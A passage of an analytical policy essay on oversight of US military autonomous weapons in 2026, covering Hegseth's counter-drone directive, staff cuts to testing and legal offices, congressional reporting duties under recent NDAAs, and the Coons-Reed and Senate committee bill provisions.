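Hegseth's counter-drone policy also pushes the officials who approve equipment to work faster. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 28 September he ordered reviewers to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks. He wanted faster safety reviews and radio-frequency permits, and cybersecurity approvals in days or weeks instead of months. Under a corrected version dated 5 November, officials were to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Task Force 401, the counter-drone body now under the portfolio manager.

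The policy could correct a bias toward too much caution. Officials may lose their careers for approving a dangerous system, but they seldom suffer for delaying a good one, even if a drone kills somebody in the meantime.

The policy could also overcorrect. Suppose a dangerous fault in a system would do 20 times as much harm as the delay needed to find it. Reviewers should then hold up any system with more than a 5 per cent chance of such a fault. Suppose also that a reviewer expects 20 units of blame for approving a faulty system, after allowing for the chance that nobody traces the fault to him. His own threshold then depends on how much a recorded delay would hurt him.

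| Cost to the reviewer of a recorded delay | Chance of a fault above which he holds up the system |
|---|---|
| 0 units | Any chance at all |
| 1 unit | 5 per cent |
| 2 units | 10 per cent |
| 10 units | 50 per cent |

With no penalty, the reviewer is too careful, and with a penalty of 1 unit he does what the Pentagon should want. With a penalty of 10 units, he approves systems that have a nearly even chance of being dangerous. The real penalty is unknown and may be small, but the reports go to a task force whose job is to get counter-drone equipment into use. A reviewer who thinks his name on its list will hurt his next promotion has a strong reason to approve.

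The new records will show leaders where approvals stall and why. But they monitor reviewers, and leaders also need to know how the weapons perform. A matching record of approved systems that later failed would balance the incentive. Task Force 401 could keep one fairly easily, since the September memo already made it the repository for shared hazard assessments.

Lawyers must also now send their completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). This means a lawyer working for the body that wants the weapon sees the reviews before the general counsel does. Hegseth removed two passages from the September version, one naming a deputy general counsel for this work and one promising that person's help in coordinating a review before fielding.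 The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change, which may be only administrative.

Much of this equipment would probably be exempt from the senior review anyway, because it is defensive and supervised by an operator. That makes the ordinary safety and legal reviews more important. Hegseth's order applies to bases and infrastructure inside the United States, where civilian aircraft may be flying nearby. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly jets in 2003 were also defending against a real threat.

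### Fewer people to ask

The director of operational testing can tell a defence secretary whether a weapon works, and the director's office is not responsible for delivering it. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered that office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, and Hegseth argued that much of the office's work duplicated what others did. Some of it may have, but the office still oversees tests of ships, aircraft and missiles, as well as drones and their frequent software updates.

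Three months earlier Hegseth had dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. The dismissals did not change the law, and their successors still have to review the legality of weapons. However, a military lawyer who saw the dismissals might hesitate to write an unwelcome opinion. The civilian-harm specialists had also lost much of their capacity by the time of the Minab strike.

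The responsible-AI office was also stretched. It had only three people, while the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026, according to the GAO. The GAO found that by that April the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. It had completed about 55 per cent, short of its own target of 76 per cent by the end of fiscal year 2025, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). A council that was supposed to coordinate the work had gone months without meeting.

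Completed tasks are a poor measure of safety, and GAO noted that the Pentagon had no measure of whether its responsible-AI rules were being applied in its systems. NPR reports that, according to officials, AI projects that include weapons do not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, defends moving the office under the research chief, saying the change lets it work "much more quickly". This fairly answers analysts who feared the move would bury the Pentagon's AI projects, but it doesn't address the office's other job of warning the deputy secretary when one of those projects is unsafe.

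### The case for speed

The administration mainly argues that delay also kills people. In his June memorandum, Hegseth wrote that America's adversaries together produce millions of unmanned systems a year and that the United States had been slow to field its own. Drones have repeatedly flown over American bases without permission. A spokesman for Task Force 401 said it would "not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

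Autonomous weapons may also keep American troops out of danger. CSIS describes the rescue of two airmen whose F-15E was shot down over Iran in April 2026, which took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. An uncrewed aircraft would not have needed a rescue. A reviewer who delays such an aircraft for a year can leave crews flying dangerous missions for longer, even if no inquiry ever examines that decision.

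The administration also argues that it is strengthening civilian control. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), soldiers answer through their commanders to a president whom voters chose. On this view, review boards and cautious officials can obstruct elected leaders as much as a disobedient general can. This argument is consistent with Feaver's view that an agent who stalls a lawful order is shirking.

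Both arguments are strong reasons to remove reviews that find nothing, but weaker reasons to cut the staff who find problems. A review with 46 people may well take longer than one with twice as many, and a leader who skips it moves faster but knows less. Orders move quickly down a short chain of command, but bad news will not reach the top unless somebody in the chain has the job of looking for it and can report it safely.

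### Whether this is drift

Trump and Hegseth want more autonomy in weapons, and they have said so in signed orders and public speeches. They have openly ordered this delegation, so anyone who objects to it has a complaint against them, and American voters can act on that complaint.

But wanting more autonomy in general doesn't settle what a particular weapon may do. In the earlier example, an update lets a drone attack the closest match when it loses the vehicle an operator chose. If somebody explained that change to Hegseth, he might approve it or he might be horrified. If nobody does, it is still drift, however enthusiastic he is about drones. And if he did not hear because he had cut the offices that would have told him, he would bear more of the responsibility than McNamara did for the eight zeros, because McNamara believed he had a working check.

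The deputy secretary will get updates from the portfolio manager, and Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the leaders of the department's main AI projects to demonstrate their progress to him every month. All of these reports come from people whose success depends on the programmes, as did the assurances that Replicator was on track.

Congress is in a worse position because Pentagon officials must now coordinate with the portfolio manager before they talk to Congress about the design, testing or purchase of the drones in his portfolio. A tester with doubts about a programme would have to raise them first with the person who runs it. Written reports to Congress may also be less informative than they seem. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that AI could draft one in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). The time savings are appealing, since about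 1,400 reports were required in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, and a good AI summary may be better than a tired official's. But if an AI program drafts a report from the papers an office gives it, its draft will omit any problem the office left out.

The new command does give senators one opportunity for oversight, because they must confirm its four-star commander. If Trump nominates someone in 2027, senators can ask at a public hearing which of the command's weapons can choose their own targets and who would tell the commander if that changed.

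## Congress: reporting duties and the proposed statute on autonomous weapons

A confirmation hearing is soon over, and for the rest of the year Congress depends largely on what the Pentagon reports to it. The annual defence acts for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 each added a duty to report on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing the review of these weapons into law, where a deputy secretary could not change it. (The annual act, called the National Defense Authorization Act or NDAA, sets military policy and authorises spending. Separate appropriations acts provide the money.)

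### Three duties to report

The Pentagon must submit all three reports to the congressional defence committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of the House and Senate. The Congressional Research Service outlines these duties, and *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) assesses how they have developed.

| Law | What the Pentagon must report | When |
|---|---|---|
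| Section 251, fiscal 2024 | Any change to Directive 3000.09, and the reasons for it | Within 30 days |
| Section 1066, fiscal 2025 | The approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver | Every year through 2029 |
| Section 1061, fiscal 2026 | Any waiver under the directive, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration | Within 30 days |

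The directive update that Trump ordered in June 2026 is a test of section 251. If Hegseth issued a new version on the due date, 3 September, the committees should have heard about it by 3 October. Some members of Congress may therefore know whether the new directive exists, although the public does not. Because the notice comes after the change, it gives the committees no chance to object to a draft.

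Section 251 also covers only the directive itself. Hegseth's June memorandum on drones, which may weaken enforcement of exemptions, was a separate document, so Pentagon lawyers could reasonably argue that the committees were not entitled to notice of it.

The yearly report under section 1066 is the broadest of the three. In the 2026 act, Congress extended it to the legal reviews of these weapons, as AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* shows. At least one report should have come due by now, but nothing public indicates whether the committees received it. If they did, a few dozen legislators may know the answer to a question the Pentagon has declined to answer publicly since 2023.

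The 2026 act is more specific about secrecy. The Pentagon must send its notice of a waiver in unclassified form, though it may add a classified annex. A committee could in principle publish the unclassified part, but the defence secretary decides what belongs in the annex and could put almost everything there. No waiver notice appears to have become public since the law took effect in December 2025. The Pentagon may have granted no waivers, or the committees may have kept the notices private.

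Section 1061 contains no penalty for a late notice. A committee can ask for a missing notice, hold a hearing, or put a condition in the next year's bill, as Congress did to obtain the cyber memorandum in 2019. All of these take time, and the committee must first suspect that a notice is missing.

The 30-day deadline for reporting a waiver is also rather long, given that the Pentagon can grant one only for an urgent need. By comparison, the Pentagon has 48 hours to tell Congress that it has used a cyber capability as a weapon. If the deputy secretary had waived a review on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, the notice would not have been due until 30 March. The delay does less harm when the waiver covers a weapon still in development.

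### What the notices leave out

The reporting duties follow the directive's categories, so Congress hears least about the weapons the Pentagon classes as exempt. Suppose the armed forces have 40 weapons with some ability to find targets. They class 30 as semi-autonomous and seven as supervised defensive weapons, all exempt from senior review. Senior officials review two of the remaining three and waive review of the other. The committees should hear about those three. They might also hear about the seven defensive weapons, if the Pentagon counts them as lethal autonomous weapons for the yearly report, but they would hear nothing about the 30 semi-autonomous weapons.

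Any mistakes or evasions are likely to be among those 37 exemptions. Offices already have to document each exemption, so the Pentagon could give Congress a list with little extra work. Congress could then ask its auditors at the GAO to inspect a sample. If four of the 37 exemptions were wrong, auditors who examined ten at random would have about a 73 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four. They would need access to the software and somebody who understood it, but they would not need any office to admit a mistake.

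Even a list would omit the drone in the earlier example. It became autonomous through its third software update, and Pentagon officials could not report the change because they had not noticed it.

A report of no waivers would be ambiguous too. Section 1061 applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot avoid the requirement by renaming the policy. But if a new directive required senior review of fewer weapons, there would be fewer reviews to waive, and the committees might mistake the drop in waivers for greater caution. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the Pentagon must give the expected duration of a waiver but need not tell Congress when it extends one, so a waiver meant for six months could last for years. They suggest requiring a new notice for each extension and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

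Target-recommendation systems fall outside all three duties unless they are part of a weapon. Another section of the 2026 act may cover some of them. It requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A major system is one with at least 500 users a year in the department. Maven probably qualifies, but a targeting tool used by one small unit probably does not. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems might have very few users.

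The same act created a steering committee on advanced AI, which must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and cover safeguards to keep appropriate human decision-making. Congress will be getting this advice from a committee led by the deputy secretary, who can waive a weapon's review, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who can request the waiver. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due.

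### The Coons-Reed bill

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a much more ambitious proposal on 8 June 2026. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Coons holds the same position on the subcommittee that writes the Pentagon's budget. Liang reports that the Armed Services Committee's Republican majority accepted much of their text into the committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, which was finished on 10 June.

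He describes the committee's draft as codifying the directive's existing review, but the draft largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which would change that review considerably.

| Subject | 2023 directive | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves development | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | The under secretary for research and engineering |
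| Who approves fielding | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | The same under secretary, after consulting the vice chairman |
| When the first approval must come | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| How long approval lasts | Until a substantial change | Three years |
| Waiver of the review | Deputy secretary, for urgent military need | None, although the under secretary can postpone an updated legal review |

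The earlier start and the three-year limit are both improvements. Under the limit, an office would have to defend a weapon again even if nobody had admitted to changing it. The bill would also reopen exemptions that the Pentagon granted under the directive, unless the weapon fitted one of the bill's own exceptions. However, a "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon would count as approved. The bill does not define "substantially similar", and the office that wrote the drone's third update would probably have described the updated drone that way.

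Giving the decision to one under secretary, the research chief, is a step backwards. Under the directive, the under secretary for policy votes in both rounds and is the civilian least involved in building or buying weapons. The bill gives that official no vote. The research chief now supervises the chief AI officer, so the person responsible for spreading AI through the department would also decide whether each system was ready.

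The bill covers any "artificial intelligence capability" under development or being fielded, as well as autonomous weapons. If all 378 of the department's reported uses of AI needed approval every three years, the under secretary for research would have to verify 126 a year, or about one every two working days. At that rate, the under secretary would be relying on someone else's summary.

On a first reading, this breadth would bring in target-recommendation systems, but the bill also exempts "systems that are not weapon systems". Maven's managers could cite that exemption, and a critic could reply that reading it that way would leave the bill's many references to AI capabilities with little to cover. Congress should settle the point in the text, since the school at Minab shows what may be at stake. Patriot would stay exempt because the bill keeps the earlier exclusion for supervised weapons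 that intercept very fast or very numerous attacks, and no longer requires that they defend something nearby.

The bill tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon has left undefined since 2012. It sorts weapons into two levels by the risk to life if they fail. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate or high risk. But the bill does not specify how much judgment a person must exercise at either level, and it does not make the review stricter for Level 2 weapons.

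### A veto for the committees

The most original part of the Coons-Reed bill concerns weapons that no operator continuously monitors, such as a drone that keeps searching for targets after an enemy has jammed its radio. The defence secretary could field such a weapon outside the bill's normal rules only if he completed the review, determined that the weapon was safer and more reliable than approved alternatives with continuous supervision, and notified the four defence committees. Any one of the committees could then stop him by objecting within 30 days.

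Committees would thus hear about such a weapon while they could still act. A committee that let the 30 days pass would also find it hard to complain later that it had not been consulted. The comparison with supervised weapons is less demanding than it looks, because a supervised drone may not work at all under heavy jamming, and an autonomous one would then easily be more reliable. The secretary would still have to show that the autonomous weapon was safer.

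The committee veto may not survive in court. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by the vote of one chamber and must pass a law instead. A committee has an even weaker claim to that power than a chamber does. Departments often respect a committee's objection anyway, because they will need its support for next year's budget, but a defence secretary who wants to act quickly might not.

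### Records, incidents and nuclear launch

The Senate committee added several requirements that the Coons-Reed bill lacks. Liang notes that the committee also drew on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Under the committee's text, operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and end an attack. The system must also have a fail-safe that allows manual control and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

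Target records would give an inspector the log needed to catch the commander who lowered his weapon's threshold. But they may not capture the "logic" of a neural network, because they might contain the image, the score and the software version without explaining why the score was high. A one-way attack drone also destroys its log, and jamming may stop it from transmitting a copy. A simpler rule would require the launcher to save the settings that crews load before launch. This would preserve the threshold the commander set, though not what the drone's sensors detected.

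The requirements for intervention raise a harder problem, because nobody can intervene in a weapon that has lost its radio link. Read strictly, the committee's text might rule out the autonomous missiles and drones that the Pentagon most wants for a war with China, even though the same bill tells the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy. An exception like the one in the Coons-Reed bill would avoid that, provided the committees accepted the weapon.

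The committee would also create an incident repository to collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A repository could have brought together the scattered warnings about Patriot before the 2003 shootdowns, though it would have helped Navy pilots only if the Navy had access to it. It would also depend on people reporting their own near misses, and a unit that expected a reprimand would probably not do so. Civil aviation encourages reporting by giving some protection to pilots who report their own mistakes.

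The last major provision would ban the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought a similar ban in 2023. The provision would prevent an American version of the Soviet "dead hand", but it would still allow AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. It also might not cover software that warns of an incoming attack. A president with ten minutes to act on a false warning would be making a human decision in much the same sense as the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado.

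### Slotkin's bill and the House version

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, was one of several senators with a competing proposal. Liang finds the committee's text less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' bills, including Slotkin's. The Coons-Reed bill forbids the Pentagon to use AI to track people in the United States without a warrant but exempts activities that follow "applicable provisions of law", which helps explain the criticism. Because the exception covers whatever the law already allows, the ban would not address Anthropic's complaint that the law was not written for AI surveillance.

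The House committee's version is less prescriptive. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and let the Pentagon decide most of the content. The policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force.

The House's requirement to identify those people is useful. After White's death in 2003, investigators could identify the officer who ordered the launchers to ready. There may be no equivalent person when software has recommended a target, an analyst has glanced at it and a headquarters has approved a long list. But a named commander may not know the weapon's settings, and the House version does little to ensure that he does. A combined version would be better than either, because investigators would get more evidence under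 the Senate text and somebody to question under the House text.

Neither fully deals with waivers. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate committee's version does not directly address the directive's waiver process, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant waivers. If the final law is equally vague, the first dispute over its meaning may arise inside the Pentagon during an emergency.

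### The bill in December 2026

Congress has not yet passed any of this. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version of the NDAA in July to protest the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026) reports that the House passed its own version eight days later, 216 to 212, and that its leaders planned to attach a disputed voter-identification bill.

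On 3 December John Thune, the Senate majority leader, took a procedural step towards combining the NDAA with a stopgap spending bill to avert a government shutdown on 11 December. He said negotiators had brought the NDAA to a point where it could pass if paired with another bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Political Wire's *Thune Eyes 'Megadeal' as Shutdown Looms* (2026) relayed on 7 December that senators were about to release the text, while House Republican leaders preferred to pass the stopgap first and consider the NDAA a week later.

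Until the text is public, outsiders cannot know which provisions on autonomous weapons have survived. Disputes over Iran and voting held up the bill, so its fate is weak evidence of what members think of autonomous weapons. Supporters of the new rules put them in the NDAA because Congress passes one every year. But a member who likes those rules may have to vote against the whole bill to oppose a war.

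### Congress as a principal

Congress has many reasons to be suspicious of the Pentagon at the moment. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between them. Congress needs information to act on that suspicion, but almost all the information that the reporting duties produce comes from the Pentagon itself.

The information is also scattered among committees. Notices about autonomous weapons go to the armed services and appropriations committees. The CIA, which the directive does not cover, answers to the intelligence committees. If the CIA borrowed a drone that the Pentagon had fielded under a waiver, the first group of committees would know about the waiver, but the intelligence committees would oversee the strike. Only members and staff with the right clearance could read a classified annex about the drone, and they could not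 simply show it to an engineer they trusted.

Many members also want these weapons sooner. The Senate Appropriations Committee, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, complains of the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys innovative technologies. It recommends nearly $92 billion above the request for a group of priorities that includes munitions, drones and defences against drones. Coons and Reed share the goal of wider use and wrote it into the first lines of their bill.

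In delegation theory, delegating is safer when both parties share the same aims. But a senator and a commander can agree that the country needs 60,000 drones and still disagree about when a drone should fire. A senator who is pleased with the pace of deliveries has little reason to find out about that disagreement. If members keep adding money for drones without asking how many are exempt from review, Congress's ignorance will be partly its own choice.

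Congress has considerable powers when it uses them. The best known is its control of money, but a committee that is trying to buy more drones cannot convincingly threaten to stop buying them. It could more plausibly withhold part of the budget of an office that owes it a report. The Senate also confirms the deputy secretary, the under secretaries and the vice chairman, a group that includes everyone who can approve a weapon or waive its review. Senators could ask each nominee to promise to disclose the yearly number of reviews, exemptions and waivers.

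Inspectors are Congress's best alternative to the department's own account. The GAO works for Congress, and the Pentagon's inspector general must report to both Congress and the defence secretary. The GAO has already shown that the department was falling behind on its own rules on responsible AI, and the inspector general has shown the same for its rules on civilian harm. The Coons-Reed bill relies instead on the director of operational testing. Hegseth cut that office by about half, and the Pentagon later proposed reducing its budget by two-thirds.

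In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to Hegseth to ask for a briefing within 60 days on the new AI steering committee. Basumallik and colleagues think that even a few members with a sustained interest could keep the subject among the department's priorities. Democrats won the House in November, and Hakeem Jeffries is expected to become speaker on 3 January. His party will then choose the committee chairs, who can call hearings and issue subpoenas. These are stronger tools than the letters that failed to get members a proper answer about Minab.

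### Law or directive

The main objection to a statute is that it would freeze definitions while the technology kept changing. The Pentagon took a decade to recognize that "specific target group" was too vague, but it could then change the phrase without going through Congress. If the old wording had been law, a service might have had to choose between fielding a sensible weapon and complying with an obsolete definition. Commanders would also have to wait for approvals that nobody could waive, perhaps during a war. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 takes the concern about delay much further, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

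The reply is that the Pentagon can rewrite a directive that restrains it. In 2023 it made waivers easier to request without a vote in Congress, and it is now due to rewrite the whole directive. A statute would at least force the department to make its case to Congress before changing the rules.

The record of 2026 supports both sides. The Senate committee finished its text on 10 June, but it was still not law six months later, which is about how long Senator Rounds thought it could take for an AI policy to go out of date. On the other hand, Hegseth cut the staff who carried out legal duties on civilian harm, so a statute gives little protection if nobody enforces it.

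Basumallik and colleagues suggest keeping a power to waive or depart from parts of the policy, and adding a sunset clause so that a detailed statute would expire after one or two years unless Congress renewed it. The clause would force members to correct outdated definitions, but it would also make the rules depend on Congress passing a bill on time. This year's bill was caught up in disputes over a war, a voting law and a possible shutdown. If the rules expired during a similar dispute, the Pentagon would be bound only by its own directive.

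It would be safer to split the policy between a statute and a directive. Congress could make permanent the parts that do not depend on the technology, such as who must approve a weapon, what records crews must keep, and which exemptions and waivers the committees must hear about. The Pentagon could keep the technical definitions in a directive and update them as weapons change, but it should have to show Congress any new wording before it takes effect.
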